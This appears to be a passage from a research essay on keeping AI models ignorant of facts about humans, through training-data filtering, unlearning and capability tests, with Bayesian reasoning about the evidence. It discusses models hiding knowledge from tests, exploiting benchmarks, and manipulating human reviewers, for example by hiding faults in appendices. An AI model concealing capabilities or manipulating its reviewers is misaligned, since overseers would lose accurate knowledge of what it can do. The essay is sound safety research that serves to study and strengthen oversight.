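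Choosing between versions has a similar effect on the score. Hla took the version from step 385 of training, when its score was at its peak. Hla's collection *GPT-1900 Drafts* (2026) also contains fifteen other models from February and March whose names indicate reinforcement learning. If someone tests fifteen equally good models, and chance typically shifts each score by 0.05, the highest-scoring one will appear about 0.09 better than it is. Testing the chosen model on problems that played no part in the choice would remove this error.

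It is also unclear exactly what text the model was trained on. The description of the trained version gives its starting point as "pre-1900 text". But Hla notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", and he built a separate series of models without it. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the models trained on the contradictions were also built from a model trained on physics texts from before 1905.

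Those few years matter because Max Planck proposed in December 1900 that hot objects exchange energy in fixed amounts, which solved one of the problems that Hla set. Hla also trained a sister model, *GPT-1905*, on text up to 1905, and according to its description, that model has knowledge of Planck's early work. If GPT-1900 explained the radiation from hot objects correctly, it might have learned the explanation from text about Planck's work.

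### What Talkie could program

Levine and colleagues gave Talkie a task with a much wider gap, since nobody had built a modern computer by the end of 1930. They used HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, to test a series of models trained on old text, each paired, like Talkie, with a twin trained on the modern web. Each model got some randomly chosen Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each problem. Levine and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was right.

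The models trained on old text did far worse than their twins trained on modern text, though they improved slowly with size. All the correct answers from the old-text models were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a single plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

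Luck could also explain a correct answer within 100 attempts. The encoding function contains three plus or minus signs. A program that copied the function, and changed one of these signs at random in 2% of its attempts, would have about a 49% chance of finding the answer within 100 attempts. A better test would count how many of the 100 attempts were correct, or use a function whose inverse requires several coordinated changes.

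The example also shows the difference between the two kinds of fact. Subtraction undoes addition in any century, and Talkie could learn a lot about ciphers from old books. But Python's use of the word "ord" for the number of a character is a convention, so Talkie couldn't work it out by reasoning alone and had to get it from the examples in its prompt. The test therefore measured how well a model reasons from a little new evidence, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described than to derivation from nothing.

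### Derivation or memory

When a historical model produces a later discovery, it may have derived the discovery or learned it from leaked text. Suppose that, before the test, there is a 1% chance that a model of this size can derive the result and a 10% chance that the answer leaked into its training data. Suppose also that the two cannot both be true and that either would produce a correct answer. After a correct answer, the chance that the model derived the result is only 1 in 11, or about 9%. If an audit of the training data first reduces the chance of a leak to 0.1%, the same answer makes derivation about 91% likely.

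Where the training data came from therefore matters even to someone who wants to show that a model can reason beyond it. Talkie's corpus contained some text from after 1930, so if the model wrote a program long enough to be impressive, its success would be hard to interpret. Telling a powerful modern model to use only knowledge from a given period does not solve this either. Yakura and colleagues note that later knowledge is especially hard to remove when it is connected to the question only by cause and effect.

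The failures so far are weak evidence about stronger models. GPT-1900 and Talkie are small by current standards, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, several times what Talkie learned from. Modern systems are already much better at deriving results within established physics. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer to a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. An internal OpenAI model then proved it in a 12-hour run, and four physicists who had failed to solve the problem themselves spent a week checking the work by hand.

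But those systems learned physics from human text, so they are not direct evidence about a model that never read any. Nobody has yet trained a language model of that strength on data free of humans. AlphaZero became very strong without learning from human games, but it played board games with a few simple rules and had millions of practice games.

Researchers could measure how the ability to derive facts grows with model size by withholding a fact that is certainly derivable. They could remove every statement of a known theorem, and everything proved from it, from a collection of mathematics, then train models of several sizes on the rest and ask each one whether the theorem is true. If only the largest succeeded, the smaller ones probably failed because of their size, and a developer would know roughly at what size to stop relying on the fourth premise for facts of similar difficulty.

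## The two grounds compared and combined

No developer can prove all four premises of the input-side argument, or tell from a failed test alone why the model failed it. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models that had never read certain material with models that had read it and then been trained not to use it. On one test, the two kinds of model got identical scores.

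### Models that scored alike

The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. They tried to filter out biology that could help someone build a weapon, and measured how well this worked with harmless stand-in facts. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

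For comparison, they suppressed the unwanted knowledge in the model trained on everything. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject scrambles its internal activity. Another, latent adversarial training, is meant to keep the knowledge suppressed when someone disturbs that activity.

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a benchmark with four possible answers to each question. A model could score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models had answered them correctly without seeing the question. They also built a "cloze" version, in which the model is never shown the four answers side by side. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjust for the answer's length, and take the most probable one as the model's choice.

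The scores in the table come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, one of the pages where EleutherAI released the models. A model that guessed would score 25% on either biology test.

| Model | Biology, cloze | Biology, multiple choice | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 36.34% | 42.97% | 56.05% |
| Trained on filtered data | 24.44% | 35.37% | 55.53% |
| Trained on everything, then suppressed | 24.44% | 27.42% | 56.43% |
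| Trained on filtered data, then suppressed | 23.98% | 27.76% | 56.60% |

On the cloze test, the filtered model and the suppressed model each got 263 of 1,076 questions right. On multiple choice, the suppressed model looked more ignorant than the filtered model, although its training data included every document that the filter removed.

The researchers then trained the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. The suppression quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The suppressed model must therefore still have had the knowledge in its weights, as Deeb and Roger had found with other methods. The filtered models also withstood up to 305 million tokens of deliberate retraining on the removed subject, more than ten times what the suppression methods could resist.

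The unfiltered model acts as a positive control here, and it shows how sensitive the cloze test was. If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

0.25 + 0.75k.

A score of 36.34% gives a k of about 15%, which is low for a model that had read everything. But the test has over a thousand questions, so it can detect small differences. Allowing for chance, a model that scored 24.44% probably knew no more than about 2% of the answers, or a seventh of what the unfiltered model showed. The same limit applies to the suppressed model, where it was badly misleading because it describes only what a model shows. We read the filtered model's low score as ignorance because of the records of what it was trained on.

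The filtered model's multiple-choice score, ten points above guessing, is harder to interpret. The model may have kept some of the unwanted knowledge, or it may have reasoned from ordinary biology and clues in the answers. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. When O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model and a more lightly filtered one on nearly 100,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, each gained about two points.

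Scores can also rise without any new knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers trained filtered models on documents full of deliberate errors about the subject. They expected the scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that text that resembled biology writing made the models better at exploiting the tests.

Neither ground covers what a model reads while someone is using it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer by reading a short scientific abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, but the suppressed ones often failed. A model that knew nothing about humans would presumably also make good use of a page about its reviewers placed in its prompt.

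### Hidden ability behind matching outputs

A tester might try to solve the problem by asking more questions. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested a case close to the limit of that approach, a model whose outputs match those of an ignorant model almost perfectly.

They trained one model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second, which they called the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages. The measure of the remaining difference was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

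KL = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the probability that the oracle gives to a possible next token x, and Q(x) is the probability that the imitator gives it. It is zero only if the two models agree on every token. In training, it fell almost to zero. The researchers also trained a fresh network, with random starting weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way.

All three models now behaved much like a model that had never read Korean. Lee and colleagues then taught them Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it far faster than the oracle, while the fresh network took about as long as the oracle. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, where the withheld skill was multiplication and division.

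The two imitators had the same teacher and ended up with nearly the same outputs, but only one started from weights that already encoded Korean. A provenance record therefore has to list the starting weights as well as the training data, as the owl experiments also suggest.

Lee and colleagues could also vary how much of the old weights survived. Before the imitation stage, they damaged a suppressed model by mixing its weights with random noise:

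damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × noise,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model they destroyed, and β sets the size of the noise. The larger α was, the more slowly the repaired model relearned the missing skill, and the more computation the repair took. That is what one would expect if the hidden ability lay in the inherited weights. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation.

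The models were small, and the researchers inferred hidden ability from the speed of relearning. That inference is fairly safe here because they had built the oracle for comparison and knew what data each model was trained on, but it is much less safe without such a comparison.

### Slow relearning is not proof of ignorance

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, give a good reason not to treat slow relearning as a measure of ignorance, even if quick relearning reveals hidden knowledge. Like Rathi and Radford, they chose medicine as the subject to withhold. They trained models of 113 million to 1,030 million weights on educational web text, after removing the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens.

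In some models they added active suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. They then retrained each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives results for the largest model size. The middle column shows how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting the correct answers to medical questions before retraining.

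| What Glarou and Jaggi did to the model | Rise in loss on medical answers | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Removed medical documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Removed medical words only | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Removed medical documents, then applied RMU after training | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Removed medical documents and suppressed medicine during training | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

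The two columns rank the models differently. The model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity, scored lowest on the questions but needed about a fourteenth as much text as the last model to catch up.

Comparing the first and last rows matters more for the input-side argument. The model in the first row never saw the removed documents. The model in the last row was trained to predict some of them badly, and it needed 20 times as much text to catch up. If relearning effort measured ignorance, training on medical documents would have made that model more ignorant than one that never saw them.

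There are at least two possible explanations. The filter must have missed some medical text, and suppression may have undone what the model learned from it. Or suppression may have reorganised the model's knowledge in a way that makes medicine hard to learn, whatever the model knew before. Glarou and Jaggi leave the question open. Under the information theory limit described earlier, the suppressed model has the weaker guarantee, because the removed documents were among its inputs and its weights may hold information from them.

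In a smaller experiment, ordinary training and suppression shared the running averages that the training algorithm keeps of recent adjustments. The model's loss on medical papers rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when the averages were kept separate. Most of the extra loss disappeared within a few steps of retraining, and both versions needed about 1.6 times as much retraining text as a model with filtering alone. The first version's higher loss was therefore mostly temporary damage rather than greater ignorance.

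Even the best result, two million tokens, is small in absolute terms. It is about as much text as fifteen novels, and 0.01% of what the model read in pretraining. Developers should therefore use relearning effort only as evidence that a model kept knowledge. A model that relearns much faster than a similar model that never had the data probably kept something, but ignorance is only one of several possible reasons for slow relearning.

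### One set of papers, used twice

Combining the two kinds of evidence adds support only if one can fail without the other. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter and the test had a common source, a set of 24,453 biology papers that the benchmark's makers published alongside it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model go through 15,231 of these papers and extract technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. These terms became the filter's word list. The benchmark's makers wrote their questions from papers in the same set.

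The filter therefore worked best on the material the test covered. If none of the papers dealt with a particular dangerous topic, the list probably lacked its vocabulary and the questions probably didn't cover its facts. A model could then learn the topic from the web and still score 24% on the cloze test. The 1,000 questions with abstracts came from the same papers, so they share this weakness.

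The check on the filter had a similar problem. The word list flagged 98% of the relevant documents among held-out papers, and the figure stayed at 98% when the researchers added web pages. But they chose those pages from ones the list had already flagged, so the check could not detect relevant pages that the list had missed. They tried to widen the filter's second stage, a trained classifier, by having a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. This helps a classifier recognise the same facts in other settings, but it does not add topics that the papers left out.

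Glarou and Jaggi report a milder case. They used the same classifier to choose which documents to remove and to sort the held-out web text on which they measured general and medical ability. They warn that the filtering and the evaluation may share blind spots, and they added outside medical papers and exams to reduce the risk.

A filter and a test together miss more topics when they share the same oversights. Suppose a subject has 100 topics, and the filter and the test each cover 90. If their oversights are unrelated, about one topic escapes both. If the developer based both on the same list of 90 topics, the ten missing from the list escape both.

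For facts about humans, the equivalent mistake would be to base both the filter and the test on the same psychology textbook. Salespeople and magicians know ways to direct attention that a textbook may leave out, and professional reviewers of engineering designs may know some too. A developer could have a second team, which hasn't seen the filter, write the tests using what such people know.

Separately made lists also give an estimate of what both left out, by a method that biologists use to count fish. If one list has a topics, the other has b, and c appear on both, the total number of topics is roughly

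ab / c.

If two teams list 80 and 75 topics, and 60 topics appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The two lists together cover 95, so about five are missing from both. The estimate is too low if the teams tend to overlook the same topics, which is likely if they trained in the same field.

### From odds to odds

Provenance and tests fit together through Bayes' rule. Write K for "the model holds the facts in question", and express its probability as odds, P(K) / (1 − P(K)). If the tests find no sign of the facts, then

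odds of K after the tests = odds of K before the tests × m / (1 − f),

where m is, as before, the chance of a miss, and f is the probability that the tests report facts the model lacks. If f is zero, this is the earlier formula for failed tests in another form. Provenance sets the odds before the tests. Positive controls give an estimate of m, as recall of earlier events did for the historical models, and negative controls give an estimate of f.

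All the numbers in this example are assumed. The facts at issue are what makes a human reviewer approve a faulty design. One developer trained model A on ordinary text and then suppressed this knowledge, while another trained model B only on simulator output and machine-checked proofs. Before any test, the probability that the model holds the facts is 95% for A (odds of 19 to 1) and 10% for B (odds of 1 to 9). That 10% has to cover every way the input-side argument could fail, including contamination, knowledge built into the design, inference from indirect traces and derivation from first principles. The tests miss the facts 20% of the time when the model holds them (m = 0.2) and report them 5% of the time when it doesn't (f = 0.05).

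Both models take the tests, and neither shows any sign of the facts. Each developer multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21:

- For A, the odds become 4 to 1, so the model still holds the facts with a probability of 80%.
- For B, the odds become about 1 to 43, a probability of 2.3%.

The two models gave the same answers to the same tests, so the difference between 80% and 2.3% comes entirely from their histories. Even 80% is too low for A, because suppression acts on the behaviour that the tests measure. If suppression raises m from 20% to 90%, the odds for A are 18 to 1, and the tests barely lower its probability from 95%.

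The figure for B depends on who wrote the tests. Suppose the people who planned B's data also wrote them. If B holds the facts, it may well be because of something these people overlooked. Suppose that is so in three quarters of such cases, and that the tests then always miss the facts. In the remaining quarter they miss them 20% of the time, as before. Now m is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the probability for B falls only from 10% to 8.6%. More questions from the same team would help very little. The odds could not fall below three quarters of their starting value, so the probability could not fall below about 7.7%. A single set of tests from an independent team, with m back at 20%, would lower it much more.

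The starting odds are the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody has a record of how often such training runs go wrong. A cautious auditor might put B's probability at 30% and a confident one at 1%. The independent tests would lower these to about 8% and 0.2%. A developer should therefore publish the multiplier, 0.21 in this example, and the controls that support it, so that readers can apply it to their own starting odds.

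The order of filtering, testing and suppression also matters. O'Brien and colleagues got better protection against several kinds of attack by combining filtering with suppression, and a developer might reasonably want both. But suppression lowered the filtered model's multiple-choice score from 35% to 28%, so tests run after suppression are much less likely to reveal a leak in the data. It is better to test the filtered model first, look for the source of any knowledge that appears, and only then add suppression.

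### Which facts each ground can cover

The odds differ for the four kinds of fact about humans. In the table, "control over inputs" means a developer builds the training data from simulators and proofs and has auditors check the design. The table lists each judgement beside the evidence that would overturn it.

| Kind of fact | Support from control over inputs | What would overturn this | Support from failed tests | What would overturn this |
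|---|---|---|---|---|
| That someone built the model | Very little, once the model reasons well | Models of the same size fail to derive withheld facts of similar difficulty | Weak, because a model that knew could hide it | The tests reliably catch models that developers trained to hide this knowledge |
| What kind of creature its makers are | Good, if random numbers set the simulator and its physics differs from ours | The model's guesses about its makers change when developers alter a suspected trace | Good, because the answers are definite and an invented species can serve as a control | The model picks humans out of a list of invented creatures more often than chance |
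| How human minds work and how to influence them | Good for habits peculiar to humans, none for weaknesses that any checker has | The model learns to predict human choices from far fewer examples than a control model | Weak, because there is no established control | The tests reliably detect manipulative tricks that developers planted in a copy of the model |
| Particular people and events | Strong, because a model cannot derive them | Auditors find a document, label or line of code that names them | Good, if the controls are as rare as a leak would be | The model gives one correct answer that is too specific to be a guess |

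The judgements in the second column would be weaker for a model trained on filtered human text, especially the one in the third row. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with studies in which filtering out toxic language did not reliably make models harder to turn towards bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as scientific facts, but not for general tendencies. Much of the skill of persuasion is probably a general tendency. A model could pick it up from almost any text in which one person tries to convince another, and filtering with a list of 6,178 terms would not remove all such text.

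The third row also matters most to the audit argument, so a control for it would be especially valuable. A developer could train a copy of the model on a few examples of one known trick, such as hiding a fault in an appendix because reviewers rarely read that far. Testers who did not know which trick it was would then examine the copy alongside the untouched model. If they could not tell the two apart, their failure to find manipulation in the original would mean very little. If they could, the result would give a first estimate of m for this kind of knowledge. The estimate would probably be too favourable, because someone had already thought of the planted trick.
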